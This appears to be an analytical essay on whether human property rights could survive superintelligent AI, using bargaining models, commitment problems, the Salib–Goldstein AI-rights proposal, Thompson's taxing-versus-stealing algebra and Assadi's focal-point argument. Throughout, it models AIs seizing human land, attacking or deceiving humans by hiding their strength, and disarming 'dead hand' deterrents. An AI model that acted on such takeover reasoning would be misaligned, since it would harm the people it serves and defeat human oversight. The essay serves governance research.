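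This approach suits a world with very alien minds because it doesn't require comparing one mind's wellbeing with another's or persuading them all to share values. *Skim the Manual*, the chapter that sets out the theory, assumes only that each player has goals and makes choices that reveal them. A player who would be worse off after a change will fight it, and others who foresee the fight may strike first, so everyone has some interest in treating consent as the rule. The chapter compares this with the American constitution, which no faction thinks is ideal, though each is more afraid of what a convention to rewrite it might impose.

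The comparison depends on each faction having something to fear. The same chapter concedes that a single dominant actor can override others' consent without fearing the consequences. *Welcome New Players*, which extends the theory to AI, adds that the norm of voluntary dealing could collapse if one entity grew so large that the rest of the world was not much bigger. The final chapter, *Iterate the Game*, asks why vastly greater intelligences would uphold arrangements that humans had negotiated, and answers that they must expect to gain more from using the arrangements than from trying to overthrow them. That makes *Gaming the Future* mainly an argument for keeping power divided, so that each AI remains a small player among many. It offers much less to humans who face a superintelligence that has already outgrown the rest.

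One reader of the online version objected that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, which are bad at taking part in human society. Orangutans do some things better than people, but this has not given them a place in the human economy. The reader expected humans to end up in the same position even if they and the AIs were transparent and cooperative with each other.

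The book partly answers this objection. It blames cruelty to animals on the absence of any framework for voluntary dealings between species, and it points out that humans, unlike orangutans, can set up boundaries in advance with minds they create. This is a real difference, but helping to set up boundaries does not keep them in force. The objection concerns what happens later, when the more capable minds no longer need the humans who helped set them up.

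The same reader added that a trade with a superintelligence might not benefit humans even if they agreed to it, because humans make systematic mistakes. The landowner might forget about inflation and lease her river for 99 years for fixed payments of 60,000 dollars. If prices rose by three per cent a year, the last payment would buy what about 3,200 dollars buys today. She could make this mistake before anyone had tried to shape what she wanted. To protect her from such mistakes, somebody would have to know which trades are good for her, and voluntary exchange was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

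Rights can also conflict with Pareto improvements even when nobody makes a mistake. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), with an example about a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each decides for himself whether to read it, the prude refuses and the neighbour reads it, yet both would have preferred the prude to read it.

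Respecting their rights has led to an outcome that both like less than another. They could agree that the prude will read the book and the neighbour will not, but each would have a reason to cheat in private. If mutual gain is the only reason to respect rights, that reason disappears whenever overriding someone's choice would please everyone. A superintelligence that judged by mutual gain alone might move the landowner's sheep to better grass without asking, because it had correctly predicted that she would like the result. She would be better off but would no longer decide what happens on her land.

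### What a fight would yield

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) offers a way to calculate how much a peaceful deal can give the weaker side. Fearon asked why wars keep recurring despite the losses they cause. If both sides can predict roughly how a fight would end, they could divide the prize accordingly and avoid those losses.

Let *p* be the stronger side's chance of winning the whole prize, and let *s* and *w* be what the stronger and weaker sides would lose through the fighting itself, as fractions of the prize. The stronger side can expect *p* − *s* from a fight, so it will accept any deal that leaves it at least that much. The weaker side can expect 1 − *p* − *w*. The deals that both prefer to fighting therefore give the weaker side between 1 − *p* − *w* and 1 − *p* + *s*. This bargaining range has width *s* + *w*, the total loss from the fighting itself. The calculation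 assumes that both sides know the odds, care only about their expected share, and can divide the prize in any proportion.

| | Modest gap | Very large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Cost of fighting to the stronger side | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Cost of fighting to the weaker side | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| What the stronger side expects from a fight | 0.5 | 0.989 |
| What the weaker side expects from a fight | 0.3 | 0 |
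| Weaker side's share in a deal both prefer | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.011 |

As long as fighting wastes anything of value, some deal is better for both sides. Baliga and Sjostrom conclude that unequal power alone doesn't explain war, since the expected loser could always pay off the expected winner. So the Pareto account gives a good reason to expect peace even when one side is far more powerful. But the peace may be worth almost nothing to the weaker side. If the prize is the 100,000 dollars a year that the upland is worth to the superintelligence, then at the odds in the last column the landowner would get a rent of between nothing and 1,100 dollars, compared with the 20,000 she makes by grazing sheep.

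The landowner could try to get a larger share by being stubborn. Another reader of *Gaming the Future* raised the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split ten tokens and the other can accept or destroy them all. One token is better than none, but nobody will offer more to a player known to accept one. David Friedman's example of refusing to pay off a trash-dumping neighbour follows the same logic. Stubbornness can work when the gap in power is modest, because a fight would leave the stronger side with only 0.5 of the prize, and it may well concede a larger share to avoid one. When the gap is very large, the superintelligence can get 0.989 of the prize by fighting, so no threat can win the landowner more than 0.011.

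Her best possible share would rise if something else made the superintelligence lose more by fighting. For example, if other agents punished it so severely that it lost the equivalent of 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.001, the most she could get would rise from 0.011 to 0.31. Models of when the strong trade and when they steal are largely about where such losses could come from.

### When the odds change

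The bargaining range describes deals at a single moment, but rights have to last. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how an inability to commit to future deals can cause a war that neither side wants. A side that is weak but growing stronger has to promise its rival a large enough share of future benefits to keep it from attacking now. Once the rising side is strong, it will want to break the promise. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

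The two sets of odds in the table can show how this works. Suppose that an AI and the people it lives among divide one prize in each of ten periods. In period one, humans acting together still have a 40 per cent chance of defeating the AI, and a fight would cost each side a tenth of one prize. From period two onwards their chance is one per cent, and the costs are those of the very large gap. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

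- Both sides know all this in advance, and neither can slow the change.
- Each side cares only about how many prizes it can expect, and values a later prize as much as an earlier one.
- A fight happens at most once, and the winner takes that period's prize and all the remaining ones.
- Nobody can hand over a prize before its period arrives, and nobody else can enforce a deal.

If humans fight in period one, they have a 40 per cent chance of winning ten prizes. The expected value is four prizes, or 3.9 after subtracting the losses from fighting.

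If humans keep the peace, the AI can give them at most all of the first prize. At the start of period two, the AI could fight for the remaining nine prizes and expect to get 99 per cent of them, minus 0.001, or 8.909. It will not settle for less, so humans can expect at most 0.091 from those nine periods combined. Peace therefore gives them at most 1.091 in total, and they do better to fight.

If humans received four prizes and the AI six, each side would be a tenth of a prize better off than after a war. But at least three of the humans' four prizes would have to come after period one, when the AI could refuse to hand them over. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the site Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising side would like to give a guarantee and the declining side would like to accept it. But both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising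 side is dominant. Even if the AI were sincere in period one, it might be unable to reassure anybody.

The result also holds at odds less extreme than 99 to one. With the other figures unchanged, humans do better to fight if their later chance of winning will be below about 32 per cent. A fall of eight or nine points is enough, because a fight would settle so many future prizes at once. The speed of the fall matters much more. Powell attributes the breakdown of bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power, and a slower version of the example shows why speed matters.

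Suppose the humans' chance of winning a fight falls by four points each period, from 40 per cent in the first to 4 per cent in the tenth, while a fight still costs each side a tenth of a prize. Their expected gain from fighting then drops from 3.9 prizes at the start of period one to 3.14 at the start of period two, and by smaller amounts after that. The AI can offset each drop as it happens by giving them 0.76 of the first prize, 0.68 of the second and less each time. Humans never gain by attacking, and by the end they have received 3.9 prizes without a war. But even though the AI keeps every deal, their share shrinks to 0.06 of the ninth prize and none of the tenth.

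War can also become too destructive to be worth starting. If a fight in period one set humans back three prizes instead of a tenth of one, they would expect to net only one prize from it and would accept the 1.091 instead. Their restraint would not make the later prizes any safer. Peace in this model is evidence that the weaker side has no better option, but it is little evidence about whether the stronger side respects the weaker side's rights.

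A commitment problem threatens both the rights humans have given AIs and the rights humans want to keep. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann warn that anyone who expects a rival to become capable of taking over the world has a reason to destroy it first, even if the expectation is false. An AI that foresaw such an attack would have a reason to hide its strength or to strike before the humans did.

The economist Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why bargaining over political power so often fails in this way. The Coase theorem holds that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who owned what at the start. A political version would predict that rulers and subjects bargain to reach efficient policies. For example, subjects could pay a bad ruler to step down. But once he had lost power, he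 couldn't make them keep paying, and if he stayed, they couldn't stop him from taking their money and governing as badly as before. A court can enforce an ordinary sale because it is stronger than both buyer and seller, but no court can reliably enforce a contract that decides who will control the courts.

Handing over wealth early does not solve the problem either. An AI could sign over a thousand power stations to humans in period one, but the stations would keep producing, so a later fight would decide who controls them. Only what people consume before the shift is safe, because the AI could take back everything else afterwards.

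### Deals before anyone knows who will win

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, reply that the parties should strike their deals early, while nobody knows who will become the most powerful. They compare a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources at stake with a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Most people would much prefer the guaranteed share, and five rivals with equal prospects could each have it.

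Diminishing returns explain why a party would prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, having everything is worth 1 and having a fifth is worth about 0.45. The gamble is worth only 0.2, the same as a guaranteed 4 per cent share, so the party would give up a great deal to avoid the risk of ending with nothing. A party whose satisfaction grows in direct proportion to its share, such as an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, would be indifferent between the guaranteed fifth and the gamble. It would agree to share only to avoid using up resources in a contest.

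Uncertainty also makes agreement easier, because people who do not know which side they will be on cannot tailor the rules to favor their own. Buchanan recalls that he and Gordon Tullock relied on this in an earlier book, when they assumed that people choosing a constitution do not know what their interests will be under it. The assumption fits humans and superintelligent agents less well than it fits rival companies or governments, which may be unable to tell who will build the most powerful AI. Hardly anyone doubts that superintelligent agents, if they come to exist, will be more capable than humans, so the AIs would not be signing to insure themselves against weakness. Humans would have to make the deal with one another and then find a way to make whichever AI emerges keep it.

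Once one party wins, the uncertainty that gave every party a reason to sign the deal is gone, and the winner no longer has that reason to comply. It can now choose between 20 per cent and everything. Under the square-root assumption, keeping its word would reduce its satisfaction from 1 to about 0.45. The deal depends on a promise to give up benefits after power has shifted, which is the kind of promise Powell expects to fail.

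A winner that is easily satisfied would be a safer partner. If a fifth of the resources gave it 99 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever have, even a slight preference for keeping promises would make it comply. The same preference would not restrain a winner that always wanted more. So the deal may hold if the winner has modest wants and some regard for its word, but the deal itself does not produce these motives.

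People may be more likely to keep an agreement they made themselves. Buchanan thought that people who have given their word feel honour-bound to keep it, even if they later think the terms unfair. He did not expect their heirs to feel the same. In his illustration, violations of a social contract rise from 0.001 per cent of all behaviour to 0.01 per cent when sons replace their fathers, because the sons never agreed to it and some could now expect better terms. A superintelligence that emerged after the agreement would be in the sons' position, and might have no sense of honour.

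A deal can bind the winner only if it changes what the winner can gain by breaking it. In the ten-period example, the AI would get six prizes by honouring the four-six split and 8.909 by fighting in period two. It would keep its word if it stood to lose a further three prizes by breaking it, for instance a deposit of that size held by someone it could not rob. Humans might instead keep enough independent control over the AI's computers and power supply that it would lose as much by fighting. Or the parties could require every developer to build respect for the agreement into its AI, and let the others inspect the result before the AI becomes too strong to correct.

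Each of these measures has to outlast the shift in power. The deposit is useless if the AI later becomes strong enough to rob whoever holds it, and control over its power supply is useless once it can build its own. A built-in motive would not depend on relative strength, but people would have to know how to create one that lasts and how to check that they had succeeded. An early deal lets people insist on such measures while they can still refuse to go ahead without them. If they obtain only the winner's promise, they will be no better off than if they had never signed.

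## Models of when the strong trade with the weak and when they steal

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, models an economy with no rights. Agents are ranked by strength, and each can take whatever it wants from anyone weaker. The strong lose nothing by taking, and the weak cannot join forces. Agents get goods by force instead of by trading what they own, and the economy settles once nobody wants anything that a weaker agent still holds.

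In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) added a single AI to the jungle model, in which stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones. He gave humans strengths between 0 and 1 and the AI a strength above 1. The AI takes all the resources it can use, and people keep whatever is left, which may be nothing. An AI built to make paperclips would at first need metal and have no use for farmland, but it could spend some of its metal on research until it was able to make paperclips out of nearly anything.

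A new AI has no strength, so Gans also lets it convert the resources it holds into strength. If each addition to its strength brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI keeps growing stronger until it can rob everyone. It can use only what it has already taken, so the first step must require almost no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI taking this step by persuading people or trading with them.

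### Why an AI might stay weak

Gans then argues that an AI might choose not to become strong, for the same reason that people hesitate to build a strong AI. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that becoming strong requires one that specialises in gathering power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its metal in pursuit of power rather than paperclips. A paperclip AI that foresees this will switch on research AIs, which cannot take its metal, but never a power-gathering one. It stays weak and has to buy its metal. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI's existence cannot make humans worse off.

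That conclusion is too strong even if the AI never steals, because voluntary trade between two parties can harm a third. For example, a tenant farmer loses her living if her landlord leases the fields to the paperclip AI.

The AI also restrains itself only if it cannot build a helper that shares its goal. Gans considers a helper built only to fetch resources for the paperclip AI. He argues that the helper could never be certain its work was finished, so it would keep gathering power in case more was needed. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goal, and accepts that if it could, it might take everything. A superintelligence would presumably be better than humans at solving that problem, so the argument is weaker for more capable agents. It also doesn't cover an AI that someone, such as an army, builds to seek power from the start.

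### From attack to trade

In the jungle, robbing the weak is free. *AI Rights for Human Safety* starts from a more even contest, in which humans and AIs can each attack the other or ignore it. "Attack" includes anything that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so humans attack an AI when they delete or retrain it. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
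|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein's model is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual attack leaves both sides with a third of what peace would give them. They chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends only on how the payoffs rank. They reason that a successful attacker gets to use everything that survives, while a limited attack would invite retaliation.

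A legal right against deletion could keep the AI from rebelling, but the arrangement would be fragile. Suppose humans may still make the AI work for them but must treat it a little better, so that the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and humans prefer this to leaving the AI alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, since the AI needs at least 1,000 and humans at least 3,000. Humans would also always have a reason to withdraw the right, because every improvement in the AI's treatment comes out of their own share.

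Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to contracts. An agreement never to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would survive the breach. But a court could enforce small agreements, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets 0, while an honest exchange gives each of them 3. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both keep the bargain. Each trade yields far less than the 5,000 an attack would bring, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than it would have from an attack.

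Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that adding it would generally just raise the number of trades required. That is true only of very patient agents. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth slightly less than the one before, even an endless series has a finite value, 3 divided by one minus the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, the series is worth 300, while attacking is worth 5,000. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the factor exceeds 0.9994. Frequent trading makes that threshold easier to reach. With a thousand trades a year, an agent that values next year's payoff at about 55 per cent of this year's would be patient enough. So the result depends on how much trade is worth each year compared with what there is to seize. They keep the prize for attacking at 5,000 throughout, although trade that makes humans richer also gives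 an AI more to take.

Even in the final version of their model, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. They think giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

Contract rights need support from property rights, which let an AI keep what it earns, and tort rights, which let it sue over wrongful injury and so stop people from setting the terms of a deal by threatening to damage it. Salib and Goldstein would withhold comprehensive privacy and any right to self-improvement or unsupervised copying, since these would let an AI's power grow quickly or without people noticing. Humans and AIs would thus share contract, property and tort law without having equal rights in everything.

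Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AIs of moderate power, roughly human in ability with wide margins on either side. They describe high-power systems as "too strong to do much about", though they expect few AIs to reach that level soon. An AI could ignore the damage a war might do to its interests only if it were nearly certain to win quickly, lose little, and leave intact what it wanted to capture. Humans might increase its expected losses with a "dead hand", a system that automatically destroys things the AI values if it takes over. The threat would fail against an AI able to disarm the system first.

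Trade also has to remain worthwhile. Humans could sell an AI their land and metals, but only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have no reason to keep the peace unless it still valued human labour.

### Punishing a thief or moving away

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, removes human advantages one at a time and asks at each stage whether a superintelligence would still hold back. His superintelligence does not care about human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc, and humans own the zinc.

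Suppose at first that humans can punish the more capable agent, for instance by fining it or cutting its electricity. It would rather steal zinc than buy it at the market price, but would rather buy it than steal it and be punished. So it buys if it expects humans to punish theft. They will do so only if they lose less by punishing the agent than by tolerating the theft. Thompson accepts that some thefts would then go unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

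Thompson's humans decide whether to punish each theft by how much harm they would suffer in doing so. The upland owner's sheep earn 20,000 dollars a year, and a government that weighed her loss against the harm of confronting a superintelligence might well let it keep the river. She would be safer under a government known to punish every theft whatever the consequences, as David Friedman's stubborn neighbour would.

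Thompson next supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. People it has robbed can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. If the local superintelligence is patient enough, it will take only part of the zinc, so that the producers stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works best for people whose wealth is in their skills or in equipment they can ship. The landowner could not take her river with her if she left. The rivals could also agree not to compete, and then moving would help nobody.

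### When taxing pays better than stealing

For cases where people cannot flee either, Thompson turns to the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why a bandit might govern well. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls one territory and expects to stay, gains more by taking a regular share and leaving people enough reason to keep producing. He may also protect them from other thieves. Olson called the bandit's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest, and Thompson thinks a dominant superintelligence would have one too.

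How patient the superintelligence has to be to prefer taxing to stealing depends on four quantities. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year if it steals everything, and *s* what it gets in each later year, when people have little left to produce with and little reason to try. Let *T* be what it gets each year if it taxes instead, and δ its discount factor.

Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth *S* in the first year and *s* in every later one, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

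*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the superintelligence gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is how much less it would collect next year if it stole this year, discounted by a year. The same condition applies when people can flee and the superintelligence chooses between skimming and stealing, where *s* is what it collects after they leave.

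The condition can fail because people produce too little to tax, or because the superintelligence can produce nearly as much without them. *S* is 100 throughout the table.

| Yearly tax (*T*) | Yearly take after a theft (*s*) | Lowest discount factor at which taxing is as good |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | None below 1 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 30 | None below 1 |

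Thompson assumes that *T* is larger than *s*, which excludes the rows where no discount factor is high enough. But those rows describe what many people fear from superintelligence. If its robots can run the zinc mines as well as people do, it loses nothing by taking the mines, and no amount of patience will make it prefer a tax. A superintelligence might tax people for decades while its robots improve, then take the mines as soon as *s* catches up with *T*, and its earlier restraint would have given people no warning.

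He argues that a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed to keep them from seeking power, could make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder. But patience does not prevent plunder if the superintelligence doubts that it will stay in charge. Suppose its discount factor is 0.99 but it sees a one-in-four chance each year of losing its territory to a rival. Next year's taxes are then worth 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74 of this year's, which is below the 0.78 it needs in the first row. Olson made the same point about dictators who do not expect to stay in power.

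The superintelligence's patience has the opposite effect for the landowner, because the river cools computers equally well whoever owns it. The superintelligence would have to fight once to seize it and would then never pay rent again, so the more patient it is, the more attractive a seizure becomes. Thompson's argument therefore covers people whose output would collapse if someone robbed them, but not owners of property that is equally productive in anyone's hands.

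Even people worth taxing do not have secure rights in this case. The superintelligence never buys zinc from them, because taking a share is cheaper than paying the market price. Thompson calls this taxing a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return. The superintelligence violates their claim to the zinc every year, and leaves them some only because taking everything would reduce what it can take later. By the same reasoning, Thompson argues, a patient slave-owning superintelligence would give people food, medical care and education if that raised their output enough. These people could live long, healthy lives but could not rely on any right to life, property or contract.

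The closest Thompson comes to such a right is his suggestion that the superintelligence might limit its own power. Rulers have sometimes accepted limits so that their subjects would invest more, and a superintelligence might commit to a fixed tax or a hearing before it takes anything. A miner who could count on keeping 70 per cent of her zinc might dig a deeper shaft. The superintelligence would have reason to keep the limit as long as the extra zinc was worth more than what it could take by breaking it, but nobody could enforce the limit once that changed.

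### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case also removes the superintelligence's long-term interest. The superintelligence has one opportunity to take zinc from people and will steal any surplus it finds. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's account of how Africans traded with bandits who could have robbed them. The miners produce only enough for their own needs, which leaves little to steal. If the superintelligence wants more, it has to pay now for zinc they will dig later.

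The zinc is worth *E* to the superintelligence, which could instead gain *I* by ignoring the miners and working elsewhere. Because the zinc arrives after the payment, the superintelligence multiplies its value by a discount factor β, and it pays if β*E* is at least *I*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, β must be at least 0.8. Once paid, the miners deliver, because otherwise the superintelligence would take the little they have. If β is lower, it ignores them, and they stay at subsistence level.

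Trade gives the weak more than taxation does, because they receive a price they agreed to. They can bargain because nobody can steal zinc that the miners have not yet dug. The landowner has no such power, because her river is already there to take. Even a miner with valuable skills is safe only if two further conditions hold.

A miner selling zinc to a superintelligence needs a payment it cannot take back. She can eat food before she starts digging, but the superintelligence could repossess a power station after collecting the zinc. The superintelligence must also be unable to force her to dig. Thompson lets it choose between buying from people, stealing from them and ignoring them, but a superintelligence strong enough to rob a miner might also be able to force her to work. She could then refuse only if guarding her cost more than paying her.

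He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor escape it, and it is also impatient. His own algebra suggests that safety also requires people to produce something worth more to the superintelligence than whatever it could get by replacing them. Otherwise, it can still take everything, however patient it is.

### What comparative advantage secures

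Salib and Goldstein, like Thompson, use comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want human work. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour, and Betty, a tax accountant. Alice can prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty needs a full hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour away from clients would cost Alice 500 dollars. They similarly imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but it might pay humans to do so, because its computing power is worth more to it when used to find primes.

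Alice will pay Betty at most what it would cost to do the tax return herself. That cost is 500 dollars only because there is one Alice and she is busy. If she could run a copy of herself for two dollars an hour, the half-hour job would cost one dollar, and she would pay Betty no more than that. An AI can copy itself, so the highest wage it will pay depends on the cost of the chips and electricity that a copy needs.

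Salib and Goldstein recognize this problem and reply that chips may be scarce. If every chip already has valuable work to do, using one for routine maintenance means giving up that work, and the AI may pay humans well to do the maintenance instead. That could be true for years. But scarcity also gives the AI a reason to make more chips, and as it does, the value of an extra chip falls towards the cost of making one, so wages will stay high only if something keeps limiting production.

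Whether an AI does better by trading or stealing also depends on what is scarce. If it is short of energy, which humans need to stay alive, feeding a human worker uses up the energy it is trying to save. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They hope that more capable AIs would escape this problem, for instance by inventing fusion power. But if energy became plentiful, the next shortage might be of land, which humans also need.

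The principle does not guarantee that trade pays enough to live on. Suppose that Betty needs 40 dollars a day to live and her only work is preparing tax returns for AIs. She can do ten a day at a dollar each. Each return leaves both sides better off than if they had not traded, but she still starves because she earns only 10 dollars a day.

A person would be much safer if she owned a farm. Humans who kept enough land could grow food, build houses and hire one another, regardless of what AIs would pay them. Salib and Goldstein expect such a human economy to survive alongside the AI one. Trade with AIs would then be a bonus, and people's livelihoods would depend on keeping the land.

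Comparative advantage cannot protect the land, because the argument assumes that ownership is secure. It shows that trade is better than no trade, but does not consider theft. Suppose an AI could earn fifteen dollars a day by covering the farm that feeds Betty with solar panels, while the ten tax returns she prepares save it at most ten dollars a day. Even if she worked for free, the AI would gain more by taking the farm and losing her work than by trading with her.

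Thompson also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a by-product, for example by polluting their air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But trying harder does not give them anything to offer, and they are least able to pay a superintelligence that needs nothing from them.

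### Why people do not trade with ants

Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, not because they have nothing to offer. It responds to the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could clean narrow pipes, carry things through gaps too small for our tools, or agree to stay out of the kitchen, and in return we could give them sugar, which costs us almost nothing. But ants can't understand an offer or keep a promise. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so this obstacle need not prevent trade between them.

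Her argument shows that a large gap in ability is not enough to end trade. A much weaker party can still have something to sell, often something that nobody can take by force. For example, killing the ants would not clean the pipe. The humans in Thompson's last case have the same kind of protection, because the superintelligence wants work that they have not yet done.

But ants also live on land that people want. If a builder found a colony where he meant to lay foundations, and the ants could talk, he might pay them in sugar to move because that would be less trouble than poisoning them. If the poison cost five dollars, he would not give them more than five dollars' worth of sugar, even if the site were worth a million. Speech would let the ants trade, but the cost of getting rid of them would still limit what they were paid to leave. The same limit applies to the owner of the upland, even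 though she can read a lease, negotiate and keep her word, unless something besides her own strength makes removing her expensive.

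## Whether general respect for property protects people who produce nothing

Other property owners could give a superintelligence a reason not to rob the landowner, whatever her own strength or skills. If it took her river, every owner who heard about it would wonder whether their own property was still safe. They might refuse to deal with the thief, spend money on guards instead of factories, or stop building things that someone could take. A superintelligence that expected these losses might go on paying her rent, even though she had nothing to offer except the land.

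Many people may come to depend on general respect for property. Restrepo (2025) analysed an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows in this economy, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Most people would then have to live on what they own or what others give them.

### Humans as retirees

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson suggested thinking about future robots the way an emigrant thinks about other countries. Someone who had to leave home would want a place where people valued her skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. She would not look for a country full of weak and stupid people, or choose by comparing answers to a survey of values. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, the choice is more like deciding where to retire. A retiree's skills no longer matter much, so she mainly needs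 neighbours who obey a law that protects her savings.

Hanson's main condition was that robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves. Robots could repeal a separate law for humans without losing anything they needed, but repealing a shared law would leave them without one too. If the condition held, he thought, even a modest human fortune could buy a comfortable life in a very rich economy, though not a central place in it.

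In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thought the most important contracts would be those in which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. Courts would enforce these deals for everybody, and after long enough, our descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining contracts in general. The philosopher David Chalmers had described a different ideal, in which people prove that AI systems, and all the systems they go on to build, will always have benign values. Hanson thought entrenching a body of contract law would be far easier, though he granted that it would not work in every scenario.

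Retirees are safe partly for reasons that may not apply to humans among AIs. Most workers hope to retire one day, and many love someone who already has. Anyone who wanted to rob the old would have to organise millions of people to help. AIs may never age, will have no elderly parents, and may find it easy to organise. Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees therefore holds only if AIs have some other reason to see a threat to human savings as a threat to their own.

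### Why an AI might fear being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. Drivers keep to one side of the road for the same reason. Expecting others to respect property gives people reason to work, save and build, so once they expect theft instead, they have much less reason to do so and everyone becomes poorer.

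Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could easily win a war against Alaska, and could first amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason they don't seize everything Alaskans own is that doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere else. He cites the collapse of Russian production under War Communism as an example of what happens when that trust is lost.

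Applied to AIs, the argument runs:

1. AIs own property and depend on contracts with one another.
2. If some AIs seized everything humans own, the rest would learn that ownership does not protect a group that others can overpower.
3. Each AI would then have to worry about being next, or about losing the agents it employs and trades with.
4. AIs would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy, even for those that nobody robbed.
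5. If these losses are greater than the value of what humans own, AIs do better to leave it alone.

In Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs keep the peace because they want human labour, but the AIs in Assadi's account have no use for it. They don't have to like humans either. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and spend its earnings on paperclips, and a failed revolution would leave it with fewer. An AI with no wages or property would lose nothing if the system collapsed, so Assadi wants the law to let AIs earn wages and hold property.

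Step 3 is the easiest to doubt. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested that AIs might take property only from those who produce nothing. Humans would lose everything, while every AI with a job would know that it was safe. Assadi asked him to imagine three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from least to most capable. The A AIs have jobs now, but better models will one day make them obsolete. They will then be in the same position as the humans, with savings but nothing to sell. If they help establish a rule that the strong may rob those who produce nothing, they will eventually be robbed under it.

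This works only if AIs expect to become obsolete. Filan replied that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, so an A AI might never fall behind. Assadi answered that people might be upgradable too, at least as digital copies. Filan also wondered what would happen once nobody could improve AIs any further. Assadi replied, in what he called a very speculative answer, that tastes and institutions would keep changing, so the AI that was best at making what was popular one year might have no work the next.

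Filan then supposed that the most capable AIs could never become obsolete, so they had no reason to fear being robbed next if they robbed humans. In this case, they do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent, and humans do none. Assadi thought the strongest AIs might still leave humans' property alone, because the weaker AIs would see what happened to the humans and strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest could rob the weaker AIs too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so weaker AIs expecting an attack could destroy the machines they ran on and leave little to steal. They agreed that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to break a computer that is very valuable to its owner.

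### How frightened the AIs have to be

Let *W* be everything AIs own and *H* everything humans own. Seizing human property gains the AIs at most *H*, and less if the fighting destroys some of it. Suppose the seizure also raises by *p* the chance that the AIs will later lose their own holdings. Their expected loss is *pW*, so the seizure fails to pay when

*pW* > *H*, or *p* > *H*/*W*.

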